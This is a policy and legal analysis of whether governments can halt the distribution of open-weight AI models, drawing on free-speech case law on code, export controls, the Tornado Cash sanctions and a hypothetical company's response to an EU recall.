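An American company ordered to stop sharing a model could challenge the order in court under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. No court is known to have decided whether model weights are speech, but judges have ruled on encryption programs, a program for copying DVDs and files for printing guns. Those rulings suggest that a narrow order based on what a particular model can do would have a good chance of being upheld, while a general power to license the publication of weights would be easier to challenge.

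### How courts judge a ban on publication

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the strictness of the test depends mainly on the government's reason for the restriction. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. The government has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law with some other purpose, such as a limit on concert volume, is content-neutral and must pass only intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a substantial interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Governments often win under intermediate scrutiny but seldom under strict scrutiny.

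Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech in advance. When the government punishes a speaker afterwards, the public has already heard the speech and prosecutors have to prove their case. A prior restraint keeps the material from everyone based on a prediction. It also lets officials hide their own abuses, since nobody sees what they suppressed, and encourages people to censor themselves. If weights are speech, an order to take down a published model is also a prior restraint, because it forbids all further sharing.

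Two national security cases show how hard it is for the government to block publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. The standard associated with that case requires proof that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. A publisher of model weights could cite both cases, since mirrors make it hard to argue that one more download page will cause irreparable damage.

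### Encryption source code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, the program's source code (the text programmers write and read) and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for all three, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Putting the program on a website counted as exporting it. Bernstein sued. In 1996, while the case was under way, the Commerce Department took over the licensing of civilian encryption.

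In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that the source code was expression because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The court gave no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. Officials could refuse any licence that conflicted with "national security and foreign policy interests", which gave them almost unlimited discretion. There was no deadline for applications referred to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The judges also allowed Bernstein to challenge the rules without first applying for a licence, which would help a publisher of weights in a similar position.

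Bernstein's court victories had little effect at first. A trial judge blocked the government's encryption rules in August 1997 but suspended her injunction two weeks later, pending appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption source code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The withdrawn ruling therefore has no binding force, though other courts still draw on its reasoning.

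Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students and others how computers work. He lost in the trial court, so he had no injunction letting him post them while he appealed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court thought judges should consider what a program does when weighing the government's interest, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

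### The DVD program

DeCSS is a program that decrypts DVDs so that the films can be copied. Eric Corley posted its source code and object code on his website, and film studios sued him under the DMCA, which bans tools for getting around copy protection. The trial judge permanently forbade him to post the program or link to sites that offered it.

In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld that order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It accepted that the program was partly speech. It went further than the Ninth Circuit by including object code, because there was evidence that experienced programmers can read it. But it rejected Corley's comparison of code to a blueprint or a recipe, because a person has to understand a blueprint and act on it before anything happens, whereas code can make a computer do the job at a click. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted DeCSS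 for what it could make a computer do, not for any information it conveyed to programmers. The court held that the interest in preventing unauthorised copying justified the ban.

The trial judge had given another reason to stop publication, which the Second Circuit quoted with approval. Everyone who receives a program like DeCSS can pass on a perfect copy, so it can spread around the world before anyone traces the source. Technology companies used much the same fact to argue against restricting Kimi K3. *Corley* makes it harder for a publisher to claim that ease of copying alone defeats a halt order. However, the order in that case bound only the defendants, and other sites had DeCSS, so the studios also wanted the links removed.

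Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of its function. In one from 2008, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, and the court let the prosecution continue.

### Defense Distributed's gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. The State Department treated posting such files online as an arms export. The company sued, and the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the restriction while the case went on. The Supreme Court then refused to review that decision (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*), and the two sides settled in 2018.

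In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it went on publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The company removed them from its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November the state made it a crime to distribute files that can be used to print a gun to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The company put its files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey and anyone outside the United States. Someone in Ohio without a licence could therefore get the files lawfully for most of the lawsuit.

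In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously dismissed the company's challenge. The court agreed that code can be speech but held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. It rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because nobody can use a score for a purely functional task. It added that governments may ban distributing computer viruses even though viruses are code.

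The Third Circuit requires judges to consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it communicates. Defense Distributed had said only that its files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. It had not explained what each type of file did, and it turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore never decided whether the gun files were speech, what level of scrutiny applied or whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. A better-prepared plaintiff might well persuade them.

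The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. Defense Distributed (2026) asked it in August to take up the question, and said that the appeals courts disagree. New Jersey at first declined to respond. The justices then requested a response, according to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

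### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are functional. They are a long list of numbers that people share so that computers can run them. Someone with a basic knowledge of the programming language Python can read the source code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by looking at its weights.

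Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock. Every object and act conveys information about itself in this way, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about weights, though they expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss.

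Civil-society groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla took the other side in a 2024 comment to NTIA, warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check their results, look for hidden flaws and study how a model works. Like weights, the raw output of a DNA sequencer is unreadable to people, but a scientist who publishes it still seems to be communicating. Rozenshtein accepts that scientific data may be protected but answers that people mainly use weights to operate a computer.

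A different argument is based on what models produce. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that letting the government decide what a model may say would be worse than protecting that output. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model. On that view, banning the weights restricts speech indirectly, much as banning printing presses would. Rozenshtein gives the example of a video game, which the government could not ban from sale even if the object code itself is not protected. But he adds that most people use AI models through online services and don't need the weights. This objection is weaker if the government also shuts down the hosted versions of a model.

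For an ordinary download, the functional argument seems stronger. *Corley* protected object code because programmers could read it, and they can't read weights in the same way. But under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer will probably vary from case to case. A court might treat weights as speech when a university laboratory publishes them for researchers to examine, but as a functional tool when a company installs the same file in a customer-service product. Publishers will have learned from Defense Distributed's mistake and will explain in detail how scientists use the file.

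The level of scrutiny also depends on how the model causes harm. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to an order against a model that can break into computer systems on its own, because the harm comes from what the software does, as with DeCSS. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm through words that a person reads and follows. An order based on those words looks more like a restriction on content, so it might have to pass strict scrutiny.

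Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. They argue that releasing a dangerous model would likewise add to the resources of people who mean harm. But that law concerned help given to particular groups, and someone who posts weights publicly may have no contact with any such group. A court would also want to know why the government had banned one model but not others with the same ability. Evidence like Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the reported Fable 5 results could lead a court to strike down an order.

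### Licensing with built-in safeguards

Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* proposes that lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. This is prudent, because a government that wrongly assumed weights were not speech could lose the entire system in one lawsuit, as nearly happened with encryption.

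Mark and Scher set out the safeguards in the Supreme Court's rulings on licensing. An agency must have clear standards for approving or refusing, decide promptly, allow review by a court, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. For model weights, an agency could publish in advance the test results that would lead to a refusal, decide within a fixed number of days, and go to court itself to block a release for longer. The time limits and court review in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would go some way towards providing these safeguards, but a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not.

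The safeguards have a drawback, because an agency with a short deadline could often run only some of its tests, as happened with Kimi K3. If release is automatic when time expires, a dangerous model may be released because the testers were slow. If the agency can extend its own deadline as often as it likes, it has the open-ended power that the Ninth Circuit condemned. A judge could approve extensions in exceptional cases, after reviewing secret evidence privately if necessary.

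Mark and Scher say that content-neutral schemes may not need every safeguard on the list, and they expect that an agency would need a new statute from Congress. Political distrust is another reason to include all the safeguards. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) complains that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Clear standards and a quick route to a judge would answer much of that complaint, even if courts eventually held that weights are not speech.

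### Orders against different parties

A publisher has the strongest free-speech claim, particularly if it is a university. An order would be easier to defend in court if it left the accompanying paper, documentation and training code online, since courts are much more likely to protect those than the model weights. A foreign publisher such as Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights when it acts abroad. But an American researcher who wanted Moonshot's K3 could sue to defend her own access to it, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

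A **hub** mostly distributes other people's files, as a bookshop does, and the First Amendment protects bookshops. The government's chances would depend on how broad the order was. An order requiring Hugging Face to remove a list of named files would restrict little else. An order to find and delete every derivative would also remove some unrelated models by mistake, and a court might find that this burdens too much speech. Hugging Face can choose to remove a model without violating anyone's constitutional rights, but if officials threaten the company into removing it, a court can treat the removal as the government's act.

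A **hosting provider** is the easiest target because it sells the use of a computer program without sending anyone the weights. In an earlier case that *Corley* discusses, the Second Circuit let the government require sellers of currency-trading software to register, because they had told customers to follow the software's instructions "with no second-guessing". A model that carries out business tasks automatically is similar to that software, but one that helps customers write essays is not, and those customers could object. They can usually switch to another model and keep writing, though, which helps the government's case under intermediate scrutiny.

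A private user who runs a model is mainly giving instructions to a machine, which the Second Circuit has said is never speech. Someone who writes with the model has a better free-speech argument. The government could avoid most of the dispute by banning harmful uses. New Jersey, for example, makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun, separately from the crime of distributing the files. A law against using any model to develop a biological weapon would not restrict publication. However, the government could enforce it only after someone had broken it, and officials searching a home for copies of the weights would normally need a warrant.

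### The export rule on gun files

Export controls generally don't apply to published software. But eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the rule, makes an exception for certain gun files, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

The State Department used to control gun files through its munitions list. In January 2020 the government issued rules moving many firearms and their related files to the Commerce Department. Commerce's ordinary rule would have let anyone free a gun file from control by posting it, so Commerce wrote the exception. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the transfer, and a federal judge blocked it for the gun files. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in April 2021. Commerce took over on May 26, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2021), and the exception has applied to posted files since then, as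 International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether the exception is compatible with free speech.

The exception applies to a file that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine and can produce a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, from the gun control group Everytown, calls the exception inadequate. Defense Distributed told the Third Circuit that its computer-aided design files are not ready for insertion into a printer. If that description is right, the exception has a gap, because it would not cover those files until someone converted them.

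Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. An American publisher would then need a licence to post them publicly, and an American hub would need one to keep supplying them to people abroad. The wording would have to differ from the gun rule because a gun file makes one recognisable object, while a general-purpose model can do thousands of things, nearly all harmless. A rule limited to ready-to-run weights would also miss adapters and files in unusual formats that take five minutes to convert. Defining the controlled models by their measured abilities would be better.

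Even a well-written exception would be a poor way to halt a model that is already public. Export law restricts transfers to foreigners, so a hub could go on supplying Americans if it screened its users, as Defense Distributed does. The rule would be more useful before release, when it would in effect require a licence to publish. But it would also be most vulnerable in court then, because it would closely resemble the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged.

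## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that nobody could switch off

In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, a service for hiding cryptocurrency payments. The service ran on programs that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could alter or delete, so it kept working throughout the ban. The Treasury could only put pressure on users and on the companies that helped people reach the service. A government trying to stop an open-weight model would be in a similar position. Tornado Cash also left a public record of every deposit and withdrawal, so researchers could measure how far use fell, which nobody has been able to do for a model removed from a hub.

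### How the service worked

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of payments that thousands of computers maintain together. It lists addresses instead of names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can read the address's whole payment history. Tornado Cash hid the link between the address that sent money and the address that received it. A user put a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits and kept a secret number. To withdraw the same sum to a new address later, the user supplied a mathematical proof that they knew one of the pool's secret numbers, without revealing which one. If the pool held 1,000 deposits, an observer with no other clues had a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit.

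The pools were "smart contracts", programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone sends them a request. According to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling, the developers could at first change them. In 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

Some users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy. One American donated to Ukraine through the service because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, also used it after stealing more than $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain project. The Treasury said criminals had laundered over $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019.

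### The ban and the court ruling

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its contracts on the American sanctions list. It relied mainly on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that officials later considered using against Chinese AI companies. The main websites went offline. GitHub took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, within days.

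Six users sued the Treasury. A trial judge ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit reversed on November 26, 2024. IEEPA allows the president to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Because nobody could keep anyone out of the pool contracts, he concluded that they were not property. The trial judge had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

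The Treasury also argued that its regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, whereas a Tornado Cash user dealt only with software, and that the programs were tools for providing a service rather than services themselves. He added that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The court accepted that its ruling left a gap in the law and said only Congress could fill it.

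The Treasury did not appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). It took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and then argued that the lawsuit was moot. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes the users' objection that OFAC could not escape a judgment by lifting the sanctions. Without a judgment, the Treasury could have imposed the same sanctions again. In April 2025 the trial judge ruled for the users and barred OFAC from enforcing the designation.

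Sanctions on a model's weights might survive this reasoning. Moonshot sets licence terms for large hosts of Kimi K3, which presupposes a right to exclude them. That right makes the weights look much more like property than a program nobody controls, provided copyright protects weights at all. The ruling also interpreted one word in a 1977 statute, so it would not limit a new law that named model weights.

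The decision gives developers an awkward incentive to give up control of their software. The court held that OFAC cannot sanction contracts that nobody can change, but Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. An AI law that bound only companies able to switch off their models would likewise reward developers for giving up control by publishing the weights.

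Giving up control did not protect the developers. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the Justice Department then said it would stop bringing the licensing charge against developers of decentralised finance applications. The third developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list when the Treasury removed Tornado Cash, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

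### How far use fell

The most detailed study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues. They collected every deposit and withdrawal in the service's active ETH pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
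| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Combined deposits and withdrawals fell by 72%. The studies cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of Pertsev's arrest, which came in the same week. A regulator relying on a halt order alone should therefore not expect as large an effect.

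The money in the pools recovered better than the number of payments. After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, the pools gradually refilled. The three pools with smaller deposit sizes held more ETH on average after the sanctions than before, but the 100 ETH pool held about 4,300 ETH less, a drop larger than their combined gains. A pool needs many deposits to hide any one of them, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the service still worked for people willing to use it.

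*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a steeper and more lasting decline. It followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025, and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month. The Ethereum pools also lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months, a finding that is hard to reconcile with the New York study.

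The New York figures seem more reliable for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues put average use before the sanctions at more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week. At that rate, there would have been about 500,000 deposits in the roughly two and a half years from January 2020, but their own table counts only about 202,000 for the whole period up to June 2025. They may have averaged a short, busy stretch, which would make the fall look larger. Still, other researchers also found a steep initial drop. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) puts the decline in daily deposits at about 83% in the first eight weeks.

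Accounts of what happened after the ban ended also differ. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound in the three months after the delisting. The data company Bitquery, whose figures run into 2026, reports more money in the service than ever but about a third fewer people using it. Bitquery's later end date may explain much of the difference. Balances are also a poor guide to how many people use the service. ForkLog's *Tornado Cash TVL Reaches Historic High Near $1.2 Billion* links the record balance to the funds of one cryptocurrency founder, Richard Heart.

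### Who stayed

Payments fell by 72%, but crime did not necessarily fall by as much. About $100 million a month still passed through Tornado Cash in 2024, while the ban was in force, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in SC Media's *Sanctioned entities driving surge in cryptocurrency transactions despite enforcement efforts*. That November, members of Congress asked the Treasury about this continued use in a letter published by Rep. Casten's office (2024).

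In the first eight weeks of the ban, 487 addresses deposited about $63 million, an average of roughly $129,000 each. Only 75 of those addresses had deposited before. The rest may not have belonged to new users, since anyone can create an address in seconds, but the average suggests that people moving large sums were still willing to use the service.

According to NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*, Wenbin Wu and Keith Bear of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance conclude that the sanctions drove out ordinary users seeking privacy more effectively than criminals. This is to be expected, because a law-abiding American risked prosecution for using the service, while a North Korean hacker was already on the sanctions list. Some demand also moved to Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of flagged addresses. By 2025 Railgun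 handled 71% of mixing transactions and Tornado Cash about 25%. A ban on one AI model could similarly help suppliers that check their users, if their products are good enough for people with lawful purposes.

Thieves were still using Tornado Cash after the ban ended. Its busiest day of 2026 was July 23, when one thief moved $44 million through it in under two hours (The Defiant, *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*, 2026).

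### Which intermediaries complied

A Tornado Cash payment takes effect only when someone adds it to the blockchain, and it passes through several kinds of business first. Those closest to the user reacted most strongly to the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues describe major wallet programs that disabled access to the service or displayed warnings, and infrastructure companies that refused to pass on requests. These businesses often used the same compliance software on every blockchain, which may be why Tornado Cash use also collapsed on networks with weaker ties to the United States.

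Ethermine, the mining business that had processed the most Tornado Cash payments, stopped processing them as soon as the Treasury announced the sanctions. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which "builders" assemble blocks of payments and "proposers" choose which block to add next. Most large builders kept including Tornado Cash payments for another year. In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks began leaving them out, and were still doing so when the New York study's data ended that December.

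Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the trial court's ruling of August 17, which confirmed that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. Their explanation is plausible and suggests that businesses comply more readily once a judge has settled what the law requires. But on August 23 prosecutors announced criminal charges against Storm and Semenov, which may have frightened builders at least as much.

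Even then, the payments went through. Nearly all of them now depended on one company, Titan Builder, which made about 10.6% of blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if Titan's blocks came at random, a user would wait nine or ten blocks on average, or about two minutes. Compliance by nearly nine-tenths of the industry therefore caused only a short delay. If Titan had stopped too, users would have waited much longer for the remaining small builders, which is why Brownworth and colleagues call the system's resistance to censorship fragile.

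Proposers hardly changed their behaviour. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that the two largest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash payments throughout, while some others consistently avoided them. Blocks containing the payments earned 15–23% less in fees, so the large proposers did not accept them for extra money. The researchers infer that they acted on principle, but the fee data cannot rule out that some never set up a filter.

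Many of these companies were also legally free to continue. American sanctions mostly bind Americans and people in the United States, and the ledger does not show where a company is. Brownworth and colleagues therefore measure "cooperation" and do not accuse the other companies of breaking the law.

### Lawful users, bystanders and researchers

Americans with money in the pools on August 8 could no longer legally withdraw it without a licence from OFAC, although the software still allowed it, as Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* explains. OFAC promised to treat licence applications favourably, but applicants had to disclose the sending and receiving addresses, dates and amounts that they had used the service to hide.

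Some people came under the sanctions without doing anything. In August 2022, someone used Tornado Cash to send 0.01 ETH, then worth around $20, to more than 600 addresses, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds*. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum. Some finance websites then reportedly blocked the recipients, whose addresses now showed money from a sanctioned source.

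OFAC responded on September 13, in guidance reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ*. It said its rules "technically" applied to these payments, so recipients had to report them, but that it would not prioritise action against people who reported late. This removed most of the legal danger, though innocent people still had to file paperwork. By then, many of the websites had already made their decisions.

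Researchers lost their usual source for the code when GitHub removed it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who had taught with the code, posted his own copy on GitHub. The September guidance clarified that people could study the open-source code for educational purposes, according to FindKnowDo's *OFAC Issued Guidance on Virtual Currency Mixer Sanctions*, and GitHub restored the code later that month. GitHub had removed more than the Treasury said the law required, probably because that was safer for the company than removing too little.

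A hub that received an order against a model might make the same choice and delete papers, test results and safety tools along with the weights. Businesses that unknowingly bought a product containing a derivative of the model would be like the people who received unwanted ETH. The Treasury took five weeks to explain how its ban applied to bystanders. A government could avoid much of this harm by publishing the exceptions with the order.

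### How well the comparison fits open weights

Tornado Cash could hide where money came from, but not that it had passed through the service. Anyone who wanted to turn the money into dollars usually had to go through an exchange, which could see the link on the ledger and refuse the money. The output of a banned model carries no comparable mark, and someone running the model on a private machine doesn't need a third party to process requests. Regulators enforcing an order against weights would therefore lack one of the most useful means of enforcement in the Tornado Cash case. They would also find it much harder to tell whether the order was working, because they could count downloads and hosted requests but not private use.

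The largest models are easier to restrict than Tornado Cash was because of the hardware they need. Anyone with an internet connection could use the mixer for a small fee, but most people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 only through a hosting provider or cloud company. Still, one provider outside the government's reach could serve customers around the world, much as Titan Builder kept Tornado Cash usable. Regulators don't have this hardware advantage with models that run on a laptop, because users don't need a provider to run them.

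The ban could also make the mixer worse for people who ignored it, because when lawful depositors left, everyone who stayed had a smaller crowd to hide in. A downloaded model, however, works just as well no matter how many other people use it. Its users do share tools and improvements, and without that community an old model might become awkward to run on new machines, but this would take years, and a capable group could maintain its own software.

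Hiding stolen money is also an ongoing activity, so a ban that makes it slower or riskier can reduce the total harm even if some thieves carry on. With a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, however, a 72% fall in use would offer little protection if one capable group kept a copy.

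## What a company built on the model would have to do

After a halt order, a company that has built a product on an open-weight model has to find out whether it may keep using its copies and, if not, how quickly it can replace them. No company is known to have faced this over a catastrophic-risk finding. An invented company makes the practical steps easiest to follow, but real companies have said how much they rely on such models and how long a replacement might take.

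### How far companies depend on open-weight models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a congressional investigation of three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another customised Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

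DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. The company had reason to reassure Congress, but the difference is believable. Replacing a model that summarises documents may mean changing one line of code, while replacing one that other software relies on takes months of adjustment and testing.

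In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two Republican chairs write that replacing AI models built from Chinese ones "can take months of work". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), which covered the investigation, reported a warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs use those words about foreign technology in general, with the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE as their main example. They do fear a repeat of the Huawei episode, but their wording on AI models and DoorDash's estimate both point to months for a single company.

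The number of companies in this position is hard to establish. Sales figures are of little help, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the preceding year, but a download does not show that a business relies on the model. Dependence may also grow with use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads people to improve the models, which attracts more users.

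### An invented company and an invented order

Brackenfield is an invented company in Dublin with an office in Ohio. It sells an assistant that helps technicians repair commercial refrigerators. Its 200 customers in the EU and the United States include supermarkets, and hospitals that store vaccines. Brackenfield fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on repair manuals and service records, using eight H100 chips for a week, and runs the fine-tuned model on rented servers. It also put a compressed version on 300 laptops for technicians who work in basements and cold stores without a signal. For small jobs such as summarising emails, it pays a hosting provider for access to the original model.

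Suppose the European Commission concludes in 2027 that modified versions of gpt-oss-120b could materially help someone make a biological weapon. It designates the model as posing systemic risk and asks OpenAI to withdraw and recall it. American officials persuade OpenAI, the hubs and the large hosting providers to stop supplying the model in the United States too.

The finding, like the company, is hypothetical, since OpenAI's own tests put the model below its danger threshold. But governments have already seen worrying evidence about another open-weight model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to the American model Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.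 No halt order is known to have followed the report on Z.AI's model.

### The first day

The hosting provider would probably cut off the original model within hours, with as little warning as Anthropic's customers got in June 2026. Brackenfield's email summaries would stop, but the company could send those requests to another model the same day, because the job is simple and a slightly worse summary does little harm.

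The repair assistant would keep working, since it runs from files on servers that Brackenfield controls. Brackenfield's engineers should check at once whether any server downloads files from Hugging Face when it starts, because such a server would fail at its next restart. Some programs failed this way after Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Brackenfield would be unwise to delete everything immediately, because it needs the old model to judge whether a replacement is as good, and an authority may ask what the model could do. But a stored copy could be stolen, so the company should encrypt it and limit access to a few named people. If Brackenfield had posted its fine-tuned version on a hub, it would also need to take the page down and warn anyone it knew had downloaded the file.

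Many customers would not know that the product contains gpt-oss-120b. Brackenfield would have to tell them, explain the finding and say whether the service will continue. Some customers would switch the assistant off even if the law did not require it.

The laptops are harder to deal with because some go weeks without an internet connection. But Brackenfield has one advantage over OpenAI, which is that it wrote the software on the laptops. It could have made the assistant stop working if it went a month without connecting to Brackenfield's servers. That would have given Brackenfield a usable off switch, although a technician who had already copied the weights could still run them with other software.

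### Whether the European request binds the company

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make requests of a model's provider, so a request to OpenAI would not itself bind Brackenfield. The Commission could send Brackenfield its own request only if fine-tuning had made the company a provider too.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) considers that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

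The guidelines treat training computation as roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the amount of training data, *D*. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so

*C*(modification) / *C*(original) ≈ *D*(modification) / *D*(original).

Brackenfield's training would therefore have to use about a third as many chip-hours as OpenAI's did. OpenAI used 2.1 million, so the threshold is about 700,000. Brackenfield's eight chips ran for 168 hours, or 1,344 chip-hours, which is less than 0.2% of the threshold. They would have to run for about ten years to reach it.

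A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Eight chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the lower threshold in about 48 days and the higher one in about 13 years. Because the threshold rises if the Commission designates the original model as having systemic risk, a company could be over it before the designation and under it afterwards. The guidelines do not specify which moment counts.

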